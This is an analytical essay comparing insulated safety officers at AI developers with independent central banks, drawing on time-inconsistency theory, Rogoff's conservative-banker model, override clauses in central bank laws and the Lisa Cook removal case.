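# Insulated safety officers at AI developers, compared with independent central banks

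## Why hand a decision to someone who cannot easily be overruled?

An independent central bank is a public institution that sets a country's interest rates without taking orders from the government of the day. The usual argument for this independence is that elected leaders would otherwise promise low inflation and break the promise when faced with a recession or an election. Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, similarly promise to hold back a model that turns out to be too dangerous, and later decide whether to release it. These companies also have a safety function, meaning the people and committees who judge whether a model is safe enough to train, use or release. The comparison with central banks concerns how far a company can protect those people from its own chief executive, as the law protects a central banker from a president.

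### Promises that stop paying

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when announced stops being best for the planner once others have acted on it, so the planner is tempted to break it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave the idea its standard form. In one of its examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it says it will never pay for levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can work out that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will find levees worth the money, because the alternative will be to let a town flood. So people build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

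A better-informed government would do no better here, and a kinder one might do worse, since settlers could count on it even more. A law against building on the plain would help. Kydland and Prescott stressed that officials in this position need not be "stupid or evil", or even short-sighted. Each official weighs the whole future correctly, but by the time they decide, the decision's effect on people's expectations is already in the past, and nothing makes the official take it into account.

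People accept binding promises of this kind more often than they notice. Patents are one example. Once an invention exists, the best policy from then on is to let everyone copy it. Hardly anyone proposes this, because inventors would expect it and stop inventing. Governments therefore grant patents and honour them.

### The monetary version

A central bank issues the currency and controls a short-term interest rate, the policy rate, which influences what households and firms pay to borrow. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, typically cuts its rate when the economy falters, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. Cheaper borrowing encourages spending and hiring, but it also pushes up prices if it goes on too long.

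Employers and workers agree on wages in advance, so they have to guess how fast prices will rise. If the government announces low inflation and they believe it, they settle for small raises. Even a government that made the announcement sincerely is then tempted to let prices rise faster than expected, because this makes labour cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and unemployment falls for a while.

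Employers and workers can see this too, so they bargain for raises large enough to cover the inflation they think the government will choose. Once wage contracts allow for high inflation, low inflation would make labour unexpectedly expensive and push unemployment up, so the government delivers the inflation that everyone expected. Prices rise faster, but unemployment ends up where it would have been anyway. This extra inflation is called the inflation bias. The Nobel committee's summary for the public, *Popular information* (2004), describes it as a trap and credits the analysis with explaining why governments failed to beat inflation in the 1970s.

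*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) shows that inflation settles at the rate where the harm from a little more inflation equals the benefit of the jobs that one more surprise would create. At any lower rate, the government would still gain by surprising people, so nobody could reasonably expect inflation to stay there. The policymaker in the model wants exactly what the public wants. The temptation to inflate comes from a single assumption, that the government would like unemployment to be lower than the economy's normal rate, and without it the bias toward inflation disappears. Barro and Gordon justify the assumption by pointing to taxes and unemployment benefits that keep employment below its efficient level.

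All this is theory, and Kydland and Prescott themselves wrote that their models were far from a tested account of economic fluctuations. But according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the central bank reforms that many countries began in the early 1990s grew out of this research, and the reforms were "arguably" an important cause of the low inflation that followed.

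### From rules to protected officials

Kydland and Prescott proposed a simple rule that politicians could change only slowly. They suggested that Congress legislate monetary policy and that each change take effect after a two-year delay. But nobody can write a fixed rule for events that nobody has imagined. Kenneth Rogoff's *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, presented in December 1986, gave the example of oil shocks, which economists understood much better by then than in 1960.

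A government that expects to face the same public year after year may also keep its word to protect its reputation. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) showed that concern for reputation can partly replace a formal rule. It works badly when a policymaker cares little about later years, and inflation then drifts back towards the level that would prevail with no promise.

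New Zealand, Sweden, Britain and the euro area took a third course and delegated the decision by law to central bankers with a price-stability objective. An official can respond to surprises as a rule cannot, and if the official has no election to win, the temptation is weaker. (Rogoff's best-known contribution was to suggest choosing someone who dislikes inflation more than society does.)

Delegation only works if the government cannot simply reverse a decision it dislikes, but the protection need not be absolute. Rogoff argued that an independent bank can help even when the legislature can revoke its charter, as long as doing so takes time, because the gain from surprise inflation is short-lived. He also took seriously the opposite view, that the bank is "a mere veil" and that any government with a real interest at stake will overrule it at once. Which view is closer to the truth depends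 on how slow and difficult the rules make it to overrule the bank.

### What insulation consists of

Insulation here means the rules on appointment, term, removal, pay, budget and authority that make it hard for a superior to change an official's decision. The Fed has most of these protections. The president nominates its governors and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered 14-year terms, so no single president can quickly replace the whole board. The Fed funds itself from interest on government securities, so Congress cannot withhold money from it through the annual budget. And a president may dismiss a governor only "for cause", which covers misconduct or incapacity but not disagreement over policy. EconoFact's *The Erosion of Central Bank Independence* (2025) cites an example of legitimate cause from Finland, where the central bank's governor lost his post in 1983 because of chronic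 alcoholism.

A central bank's independence also depends on its mandate, the legal statement of its purpose. Economists distinguish goal independence, the freedom to choose the aim, from instrument independence, the freedom to choose how to pursue an aim set by someone else. The British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target at 2% and lets the Bank choose the interest rate to meet it. The Fed has more freedom to define its goal. Congress has told it to pursue "maximum employment, stable prices, and moderate long-term interest rates", and the Fed itself decided that stable prices meant 2% inflation. The argument from time inconsistency strictly requires only instrument independence, since the fear is that politicians will abandon a goal they chose themselves.

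An official's legal independence can differ a good deal from how freely the official acts in practice. Argentine law allowed the removal of the central bank's governor only for misconduct or failure of duty, and only with a commission's consent. President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner dismissed Martín Redrado on her own authority in January 2010 after he refused to use the bank's reserves to service foreign debt. He went to court but resigned three weeks later. Turkey's central bank scored well on measures of legal independence even in the years when the country's president was dismissing its governors.

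In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was removing Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, over alleged false statements in mortgage documents, which she denies. On June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let her stay while her lawsuit continues. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that allowing the removal "would turn for-cause protection into little more than at-will employment" (Sherman, *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now*, 2026). A footnote allowed the president to try again if he gave Cook proper notice and a chance to respond. He did so in October, setting up a committee to investigate her and calling a White House hearing for November 5 (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). Cook declined to attend and called the process unfair (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in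 White House hearing*, 2026).

The ruling strengthened Cook's legal position, but her practical position is harder to judge, because a governor who must defend her job while voting on interest rates is under pressure whatever the courts eventually decide. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* recounts that Roberts made much the same point, saying that governors' votes would be affected if they knew any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal. Such pressure is a form of override, meaning the reversal of an official's decision by a superior, whether through a formal power, by replacing the official, or in private.

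### The same promise at an AI developer

A developer typically makes its promise in a frontier safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, what protections those capabilities require and who decides. When its leaders write the framework, the model in question does not exist, so they give up nothing by promising to hold it back. Later, the company has finished the model and paid to train it, a rival has just launched something comparable, and investors want revenue. The evidence of danger may well be ambiguous. Keeping the promise now requires a sacrifice for the first time, and unless the company has arranged otherwise, the people who made the promise decide whether to keep it.

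Developers face little outside pressure to keep a safety commitment. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, covers the voluntary commitments developers made to the White House in 2023 and later at a summit in Seoul. It found that no body can impose consequences on a developer that performs poorly under them. It also argues that competition weakens such commitments over time, because rivals can undercut a developer that spends money on safety. A California law, SB 53, has filled part of the gap.

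In one respect, AI developers are in exactly the same position as monetary policymakers. They make a promise before they are tempted to break it, and they can still break it when the temptation comes. Kydland and Prescott's remark about officials also applies to a developer's leaders, since one can believe they are sincere and still expect them to release the model.

In other respects the analogy is loose. In monetary policy, the harm comes from wage-setters' expectations. Because they foresee surprise inflation, the government gets higher inflation without any benefit, so it has a selfish reason to limit its own discretion. A dangerous AI model, however, is dangerous whatever anyone expected, and a developer earns revenue by releasing it. Lawmakers may be the closest equivalent to wage-setters. Developers argued for self-regulation when California was considering SB 1047, an earlier AI safety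 bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly on such grounds. A legislature that holds off because it trusts a developer's promise is relying on that promise, much as a worker who accepts a small raise relies on a promise of low inflation. Rival developers might also count if they rush their own models because they expect everyone else to break their promises, though that is conjecture.

The comparison with central banks is also weak on motive. The Royal Swedish Academy stresses that Kydland and Prescott's result does not depend on any conflict between the government's aims and the citizens'. A developer may have such a conflict, because leaders with a stake in the company's growth gain from a release that others would rather they delayed. Or the harm may fall mostly on outsiders, in which case the company has too little reason to avoid it even when it makes its plans. The prospects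 for insulation depend on which problem a developer has. Leaders who fear their own future weakness should want to bind themselves while they are calm, and might do it well. Leaders with a conflict of interest do better by looking bound while keeping a way out. If outsiders bear the harm, someone outside the company probably has to insist on insulation. All three problems are likely present to some degree, and the last is probably the most important for the largest harms, because the company would bear so little of the damage.

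The argument also may not extend beyond central banks. A Hoover Institution preface (2025) to the views of Fed governor Christopher Waller treats time inconsistency as a feature that distinguishes central banks from other government agencies. That seems too strong, given the flood plain example, and Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency* finds the same problem in tax policy and bank regulation. American law nonetheless makes a similar distinction. On the day it protected Cook, the Supreme Court struck down removal protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of similar agencies can now probably be dismissed at will.

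Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, proposed giving developers' internal safety teams protections like those of independent agencies, using the Fed and the Federal Trade Commission as models. One of those two agencies has since lost its protection. Caputo does not use Rogoff's model, and nobody else seems to have applied it to AI developers, so its application here is new and supported only by the reasoning given.

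## How does Rogoff's argument for a conservative central banker work?

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, argued that society can sometimes do better by giving control of interest rates to a central banker who puts more weight on avoiding inflation than society does. Economists call such an official conservative, which has nothing to do with party politics. It isn't obvious that the appointment should help, because the official will sometimes make decisions that everyone else regrets. A simplified version of the model makes it fairly easy to see when it does help, and how much harm an official can do by being too conservative.

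### The model

One equation links output and inflation:

y = (π − πᵉ) + ε

Here y is output, measured as the gap from its normal level, so y = 0 in an ordinary year. Inflation is π, and πᵉ is the inflation that workers and employers expected when they signed their wage contracts. Inflation affects output only through the surprise, π − πᵉ. The last term, ε, is a shock such as a jump in oil prices. Shocks average zero, and nobody can predict them when signing a contract.

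Society's loss, the thing it wants to keep small, is:

π² + λ(y − k)²

Because misses are squared, one twice as large adds four times as much to the loss. The weight λ is how much society minds missing its output goal compared with how much it minds inflation. The output goal, k, is above zero because the government would like more output than the economy normally produces, as in Barro and Gordon's model. Teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use nearly the same loss.

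Now give the decision to an official who minimises the same expression, but with a weight w in place of λ. A conservative official has a w smaller than λ. People first form πᵉ and sign contracts, then the shock arrives, and then the official sees the shock and chooses π. By that point πᵉ is fixed, and the official's best choice (setting the derivative of the loss to zero) is:

π = w(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + w)

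People know w and k, so they can do this calculation in advance. They expect shocks to average out, so they expect inflation of w(πᵉ + k)/(1 + w). This has to equal πᵉ, which happens only if πᵉ = wk. Substituting that back in gives:

π = wk − wε/(1 + w)

y = ε/(1 + w)

The term wk is the inflation bias. It is present every year whatever the shock, and it doesn't raise output, since k doesn't appear in the equation for output. A more conservative official has a smaller w and so a smaller bias, but a smaller w also leaves output more exposed to shocks. After a bad shock of −1, an official with w = 1 lets inflation rise by half a point and output falls by half a point, while an official with w = 0 holds inflation steady and output falls by a full point.

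### A worked example

Averaging society's loss over all possible shocks, and writing σ² for their variance (how large they typically are), gives:

w²k² + (w² + λ)σ²/(1 + w)² + λk²

The terms are the cost of the bias, the cost of shocks, and the cost of never reaching k, which no monetary policy can remove. Setting λ = 1 and k = 1 gives these expected losses:

| Who decides | Shock variance 1 | Shock variance 4 |
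|---|---|---|
| The government itself (w = 1) | 2.5 | 4 |
| An official who cares only about inflation (w = 0) | 2.0 | 5 |
| The best official | 1.73 (w ≈ 0.31) | 3.47 (w ≈ 0.53) |
| A government that could bind itself perfectly | 1.5 | 3 |

The last row is a benchmark in which a government keeps a promise of zero average inflation while still responding to shocks as society would like.

When the variance of shocks is 1, an official who cares only about inflation eliminates a loss of 1 from inflation bias and raises the loss due to shocks from 0.5 to 1, so society is better off. When the variance is 4, the same official still eliminates the loss of 1 but raises the loss due to shocks from 2 to 4, so society would be better off not delegating. The break-even variance in this example is 2. The best official does better than either extreme in both cases, but recovers only about three quarters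 of the gain from perfect commitment when the variance is 1 and about half when it is 4.

As long as there are any shocks, the best official is somewhere between one who weighs inflation and output as society does and one who cares only about inflation. Making the first official slightly more conservative immediately lowers the inflation bias. The response to shocks gets slightly worse, but it was exactly right before, and a tiny departure from the best response adds almost nothing to society's loss. A little conservatism therefore always helps. Making the second official slightly less conservative creates a tiny bias, which adds even less to society's loss because the loss depends on the square of inflation. Output gets noticeably more protection from shocks in return, so total conservatism is never best.

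This is the intuition behind Rogoff's theorem that the ideal official's weight on inflation is "large, but finite". In the example, the best official weighs inflation about 3.2 times as heavily as society does when the variance is 1, and about 1.9 times when it is 4. Rogoff proved that the best weight lies between the extremes, and Eijffinger, Hoeberichts and Schaling later solved for it exactly in *Optimal conservativeness in the Rogoff (1985) model* (1995).

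### What the result assumes

Rogoff assumes that the appointment holds, even though once people have signed their contracts, the legislature wants more inflation than the official will deliver. In his 1986 conference paper, he expects Congress to complain but reappoint the official, because next year's expectations depend on the reappointment. McCallum objects in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that delegation only relocates the problem, since a government that would break a promise about inflation could also break a promise about who decides. Referees had raised a similar complaint when Rogoff first tried to publish. Rogoff's answer relies on the time it takes to reverse a central bank. He suggested that this delay arises because surprise inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors, so some legislators will have a motive to stall unless the legislature is unanimous.

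The public also has to know what the official wants. The economist Matthew Canzoneri argued that the public can never know this, in which case appointing a conservative would not change expectations. Rogoff answered that rough knowledge is probably enough. People can learn something from a candidate's career, past statements and friends, and appointing from a pool of likely conservatives should still lower expected inflation.

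Finally, the official has to control the policy. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, relaxed this condition by assuming that actual policy is a blend of what the official wants and what society wants. They found that policy depends on the official's degree of independence multiplied by the extra weight the official puts on inflation. In the example with variance 1, an official with full control should weigh inflation 3.2 times as heavily as society. An official with half the control would need to weigh it about 5.5 times as heavily to produce the same policy. Extra conservatism can therefore make up for weak independence, but not for a complete lack of it.

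Later economists proposed alternatives to relying on the official's temperament. Susanne Lohmann proposed letting the government overrule the official, but with a penalty for doing so. Svensson (1997) showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, "Conservative" Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* that a suitably chosen inflation target can do better than a conservative official in simple cases.

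### The cost of too much caution

In Rogoff's example of an over-conservative official, a government that suddenly needs money for a war might reasonably let inflation erode part of its debt, but a central banker who cares only about inflation would refuse. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, Rogoff (2021) thought something like this had happened in the 2008 financial crisis. He thought central banks had become dogmatic about their inflation targets and were too slow to set them aside, and that this made the recession deeper and longer.

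Germany's Bundesbank is probably the best-known candidate for a central bank that was too conservative. In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994), Debelle and Fischer compared how much output countries lost when they brought inflation down. In the early 1980s, Germany lost output worth about 3.6% of GDP for each percentage point it took off inflation, and the United States lost about 1.8%. This is surprising, because the Bundesbank had an excellent reputation, and a trusted central bank should be able to reduce inflation with little loss of output. Debelle and Fischer also found that, across industrialised countries, output losses in recessions were larger where the central bank was more independent.

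Other evidence in the same paper counts against the trade-off. Rogoff's model implies that if countries face similar shocks and differ mainly in how conservative their central bankers are, those with steadier inflation should have less steady output. In data from 1960 to 1992, countries with steadier inflation also tended to have steadier growth, although the relationship is not statistically significant without Greece. Debelle and Fischer suspected that countries with independent central banks also had more disciplined governments and more capable staff, and so suffered fewer self-inflicted shocks. That seems plausible, but it means we can't learn much about the size of the trade-off by comparing countries.

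There is also little sign that countries choose their degree of central bank independence the way the model recommends. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts used data from 19 industrialised countries to test four factors that should matter, and only the benefit from surprise inflation had a significant effect. The size of shocks, which drives the difference between the two columns of the table, had no significant effect.

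### Translating the model to a release decision

At an AI developer, inflation corresponds to the danger the company accepts when it releases a model. The over-ambitious goal k corresponds to the leaders' desire for more revenue and a stronger market position than a safe pace allows, which pushes them towards release. The conservative central banker corresponds to a safety officer who is more averse to catastrophe than the company is.

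Shocks here are cases in which releasing a model is right but an unusually cautious officer would hesitate. Defenders might urgently need the model to find security flaws before attackers do, or it might be a safer replacement for one that people already use. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes the risk of moving to a stronger model with unknown properties from the risk that builds up each month an existing model stays in use. A pause stops the first kind of risk while it lasts, but people are still exposed to the second. An officer who blocks a safer replacement prolongs that exposure, much as a central banker who ignores a recession does nothing to reduce the loss of output.

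The biggest problem with applying Rogoff's model to AI developers is the expectations term, πᵉ, because a developer earns revenue from a release whether or not anyone expected it. Without that term, the output equation becomes y = π + ε, and the case for a conservative official disappears. The company's loss is then lowest when the decision-maker's weight equals the company's own, w = λ. So a company that cares only about its own goals, and whose goals stay the same over time, gains nothing by appointing someone more cautious than itself.

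Two other arguments for a cautious officer still hold, though neither is really Rogoff's. The first is that the leaders' priorities may shift between the promise and the release, because revenue may matter more to them once the model is finished. In that case the officer should keep to the priorities the leaders had when they made the promise, but need not be more cautious than they were then.

The other argument is that most of the harm may fall on outsiders. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models an AI firm that doesn't fully bear the harm it causes or captures an outsized share of the gains. Suppose such a company cares ten times as much about commercial benefit, relative to catastrophe, as the public does. From the public's point of view, the right officer weighs catastrophe ten times as heavily as the company does. This officer would look like an extremist to colleagues,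 even though most of the public would share the officer's view.

Rogoff's argument still applies to the extent that other people's expectations, such as those of rival developers, matter. With his full expectations effect and the same numbers as before (k = 1 and a variance of 1), the right officer in the last example would weigh catastrophe about 21 times as heavily as the company does. About a factor of ten comes from taking the public's view, and the remaining factor of two from the expectations effect. I'd expect the right multiple to be closer to ten, since the expectations effect at a developer is probably weak. These figures only illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured the weights.

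The model's other assumptions also fit safety officers poorly. No statute secures a safety officer's appointment. Rogoff's account of legislative delay requires someone who gains by stalling, and a leadership team united behind a release may include no such person. The officer's preferences are harder to judge than a central banker's, because fewer people have held such jobs and they have made fewer decisions in public. An officer whose pay includes company shares also has a personal stake in the release. A central bank sets its interest rate directly, whereas an officer who can only advise controls nothing in the model's sense. By Eijffinger and Hoeberichts' reasoning, a company that gives its officer only partial control should appoint someone even more cautious, but its leaders make the appointment and have strong reason to choose someone less cautious.

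In Rogoff's model, everyone agrees on what a shock is once it arrives. But leaders at an AI developer can describe almost any release as a defensive need or a safety improvement, and sometimes they will be right. Rogoff warned about this problem in monetary policy, where a vaguely worded exception to a rule invites abuse. A safety officer therefore needs caution, but also enough technical knowledge and access to judge whether a claimed exception is real.

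### Does the risk of catastrophe justify a more extreme official?

A central bank that allows too much inflation can bring it down later, at some economic cost, but nobody can reverse a sufficiently bad AI catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to AI and concludes that the worst case justifies regulation even without conclusive evidence. On this view, a model in which losses grow smoothly with the square of the harm is the wrong one for deciding how cautious an official should be.

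Svensson (2003), in *Optimal Policy with Low-Probability Extreme Events*, compared five ways of scoring losses and found that squaring them gave rare extreme events the most weight, though none of the five was steeper than a square. With squared losses, a central bank in the standard model needs to consider only its average forecast, as Svensson explains in the 2010 version of the paper. It would therefore set the same policy for a near-certain outcome as for a gamble with the same average and a small chance of disaster. That is tolerable for inflation but hard to defend when the disaster is permanent.

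So the objection is right that the quadratic model understates the case for caution. In the main scenario of Gan's model, developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Doing safety research first and resuming development later cuts this to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If those numbers are even roughly right, an officer who insisted on the delay would greatly benefit the public. However, the 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces risk.

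In the same model, insisting on safety stops working if safety research is too unproductive. Gan assumes that a rival would catch up if the leading developer fell more than a year behind schedule. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep monthly risk below the chosen ceiling and also meet that deadline. An officer who cares only about the ceiling would then give up the lead to a rival who may be less careful, and the model doesn't include the risk from that rival.

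Suppose the officer treats catastrophe as infinitely bad. If withholding a model also carries some chance of catastrophe, through a rival or through older models still in use, then both options are infinitely bad and the officer has no basis for choosing. The officer has to compare probabilities instead, and accept that release is sometimes right.

Irreversibility is a better argument for going slowly than for refusing outright. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a developer can't undo the scaling-up of a technology, so holding back preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives later. When the firm has unknown motives and private information, the regulator's best policy is to cap how far the technology can scale in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator would still want to follow this policy later, so it avoids the time-inconsistency problem. But the model's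 regulator shares the public's preferences and can impose the cap by force, and a safety officer inside a company may have neither advantage.

How extreme the official should be depends heavily on how much risk people are willing to bear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates what society should pay to avoid an AI catastrophe and finds its results "extremely sensitive" to people's willingness to bear risk. But it concludes that society spends too little on safety even under its more conservative assumptions.

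What the official is averse to also matters. Rogoff's most extreme central banker ignores output entirely, so he handles every shock badly. A safety officer who cared only about catastrophe, from whatever source, would still approve a safer replacement or a release that defenders urgently needed, because both reduce the total risk. That officer could be very extreme without doing much damage. An extreme officer is dangerous when they mind only the harms that someone could trace back to their own approval. Companies may well end up with such an officer by accident, since people notice the harm done by a released model but rarely notice the harm that a withheld model would have prevented.

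## Should anyone be able to overrule the insulated official?

It would help if someone could overrule a very cautious official who gets an important decision badly wrong, but a government that can do so whenever it likes will also do so when it is merely tempted. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992), the government appoints a conservative central banker but can still dismiss them if it accepts a penalty.

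In ordinary times the government would lose more than it gained by overruling the official, so it leaves the official alone. After an extreme shock, it would gain more than it lost. The official anticipates this and gives way just enough that overruling is no longer worthwhile, so the government never actually overrules anyone in the model. As Debelle and Fischer explain, the threat alone makes the central bank respond proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

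### What the cost has to be

The previous section's model can show how large the cost should be. With λ = 1 and k = 1 as before, suppose the official sets inflation at zero whatever the shock ε and, for simplicity, that people expect zero inflation. Output is then equal to ε, and society's loss is (1 − ε)². A government that took over would choose inflation of (1 − ε)/2, which would leave inflation and output equally far from their targets and halve the loss. The government therefore gains (1 − ε)²/2 by overruling the official.

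If overruling carries a penalty of 2, in the same units, the government does it only when |1 − ε| is above 2, which means a shock below −1 or above 3. The range is lopsided because the government wants more output than normal even without a shock. If shocks follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, the government overrules the official in about one year in six.

To avoid being overruled in those years, the official has to move inflation toward the government's preferred rate, but only until the government's gain from overruling falls to 2. In this example, that means setting inflation within one point of the preferred rate.

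| Shock | Inflation the government would choose | Its gain from overruling an official who stays at zero | Inflation set by an official who avoids being overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| −3 | 2 | 8 | 1 |

After a shock of −3, society's loss would be 16 if the official kept inflation at zero. If the threat of being overruled makes the official accept one point of inflation, the loss falls to 10. The government's own choice would have cut it to 8. So the threat recovers most of the available benefit when it matters most, and inflation stays at zero in ordinary years.

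If the penalty for overruling is below 0.5, the government overrules this official even when there is no shock. Workers would learn to expect that, the inflation bias would return, and delegation would achieve nothing. In a year without shocks, the government gains k²/2 from overruling, where k is its ambition, so restraining a government twice as ambitious takes a penalty four times as high.

The gain from overruling the official also depends on what people expect. If wage contracts already allow for one point of inflation, the gain in an ordinary year is 2 instead of 0.5. A cost of 1 would then protect an inflexible official if everyone expected the official to prevail, but not if everyone expected the government to win. A central bank's reputation for being left alone therefore helps protect it.

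### Why a record without overrides proves little

The official in the last two rows of the table gave way under threat, but an outsider counting overrides would find none. The count would also be zero if the official had full protection or had always agreed with the government. Similarly, if a company's leaders have never rejected a safety recommendation, its safety staff may be powerful, or they may have learned which recommendations to avoid making.

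The official's decisions are better evidence. An official who bends to a threat would probably hold firm through small shocks, then change course abruptly after a large enough one. But an official who sincerely thinks emergencies justify exceptions would behave in much the same way, so an outsider would also need to know what the official preferred before any pressure arrived.

Lohmann's model also assumes that the official dislikes being overruled, which isn't always realistic. If the government has to overrule in public and take the blame, an official who disagrees may prefer being overruled to giving in. In that case, a few visible overrides could be a healthier sign than none.

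### Override clauses in law

Several countries have written an override into their central bank laws. Under Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), the finance minister and the bank's governor must consult regularly, and if they still disagree, the minister may give the bank a written directive. The directive must be in specific terms, so the minister cannot issue a general instruction to cooperate.

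Section 11 of Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* sets out a more elaborate procedure. The Treasurer, the finance minister, must first try to reach agreement with the bank's board. If that fails, the board writes a statement of its position. Ministers may then set the policy by formal order, but the Treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for it. Parliament receives the order and both sides' statements. Section 11 is a narrow exception, because the Act otherwise gives members of the board that sets interest rates "complete discretion" and frees them from direction by anyone, including the government.

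Britain's government can use its reserve power under the Bank of England Act 1998 only in "extreme economic circumstances". Section 12 of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989 instead allowed the government to direct the bank to pursue a different economic objective, while leaving the bank to choose the means.

| Law | Who may act | What becomes public | How long it lasts | Any known use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
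| Canada | Finance minister, with cabinet approval | The directive, immediately in the official gazette and then in Parliament | A period stated in the directive | No |
| Australia | Ministers collectively, on the Treasurer's recommendation | The order and both sides' statements, within 15 sitting days | No fixed limit | No |
| Britain | The Treasury, after consulting the bank's governor | The order, in Parliament | 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and three months at most | No |
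| New Zealand (1989 Act) | Ministers collectively, on the finance minister's advice | The order | Up to 12 months, renewable | No |

If Lohmann's reasoning is right, we can infer little from the last column about how independent these banks are. The clauses may have been too damaging to use, the banks may have given way first, or no disagreement may have been large enough to prompt their use.

### The Australian argument over section 11

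An independent review of Australia's central bank recommended repealing section 11, and a Senate committee took evidence on the proposal in February 2024. The committee's report, *Views on the bill* (Parliament of Australia), records arguments on both sides. Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, argued that no government had ever used the power and that similar countries had nothing comparable. A Treasury official said the executive cannot overrule the central bank in Japan, New Zealand, Sweden, the United States or the European Union. That list omits Canada and Britain, which have both kept such a power. De Brouwer's better argument was that Parliament could still overrule the bank by passing a law, which he considered healthier than a direct confrontation between ministers and the bank.

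Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the bank, wanted to keep the clause. He thought the procedure was so politically demanding that governments would use it only in extreme cases. He expected that without the clause, a government in a crisis would rush through "hastily put together legislation". Richard Denniss of The Australia Institute, a think tank, thought repeal might even make the bank less independent, because senior ministers who could no longer overrule it openly would pressure board members in private.

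Another witness, the economist Steven Hamilton, recalled that in the 1930s, when there was no such clause, the Treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to expand government spending. The chair of the Commonwealth Bank, then the country's central bank, refused to lend the money, and the elected government had no recourse.

AAP's *Reserve Bank dual boards finally get green light* (2024) reported that the government eventually kept the override power in a deal with the Greens. Earlier in the talks, the Greens had called on the government to use it to force interest rates down. A written override gives everyone who dislikes a decision something definite to demand, which is a real drawback. The government refused, so the consequences of using the power were apparently enough to deter it on that occasion.

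Macfarlane and Denniss seem to have the stronger case. Repeal would have removed one way to overrule the bank, and the remaining ways include private pressure, which is easier to apply and harder to see. But Denniss made a prediction that nobody has tested.

### Does delegation only move the temptation?

Everything so far assumes that the cost of overruling stays in place. McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* objects that delegation only relocates the problem, and the objection also applies to Lohmann's cost. If the government wrote the rule that imposes this cost, it can presumably change the rule before overruling the official.

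One reply is that governments can't rewrite rules quickly. Rogoff's version relied on legislative delay. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) extended it in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, arguing that political institutions can slow a revision, reduce what a government gains from it or block it. They gave the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. Other economists have found that delegation works better where several people with different interests must all agree to any change.

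*Deus ex machina*, a later paper on the same dispute, answers that making revision difficult "merely postpones" the problem, and gives reputation a larger role. Postponement may be enough for surprise inflation, because the gain is short-lived, but this is less clear for an AI developer. A model may lose some of its commercial value during a delay, but leaders who expect a release could start dismantling the safeguards months in advance.

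Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, tested McCallum's claim by granting that a promise about who decides is just as hard to break as a promise about the decision. In the model, a government promises to pay a firm for completing a project but would rather not pay once the project is finished. It can make the promise harder to break by putting it into law, at a cost. If everyone knows in advance what the project will be worth, McCallum is right and delegation adds nothing.

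The result changes if the project's value is uncertain. A fixed legal promise then commits the government to paying in full even if the project turns out to be worthless, so the government is reluctant to bind itself tightly. An official who can respond to news will pay less for a bad project, so the government chooses to bind itself more. Delegation makes governments willing to accept stronger promises, though it doesn't make any given promise harder to break.

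This seems to be the most useful reply for AI developers. If a company could specify in advance exactly which test results should stop a release, a published rule would work as well as a safety officer with the same protection. It usually can't, because nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. A company might therefore reasonably reject a rigid rule but still agree to be bound by an officer's judgement. But Perino's official has to share the government's original aims and respond at least partly to new information, so an officer who refuses every release would not provide this benefit.

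McCallum also doubted that a central bank needs any outside restraint. It could choose not to exploit people's expectations while still responding to shocks, and its reputation gives it a reason to make that choice. A developer's leaders could also restrain themselves, but they would have to do so every time they were tempted, and their reputation protects the public only if outsiders can find out when they gave in.

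Publicity helps restrain a government from overruling its central bank. When the government must publish its order and the bank's objections, voters learn that it broke its promise and whom to blame for the result. Publicity can't stop a government that is willing to accept the political consequences, and it restrains only those whose audience would object to the override.

### What a company should copy

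The people who control a company can always overrule its safety officer, because they can change its internal policies. Leaving an override clause out of those policies doesn't remove that power; it only leaves the company without an agreed way to use it. The choice is therefore about how difficult an override should be and who should find out about it.

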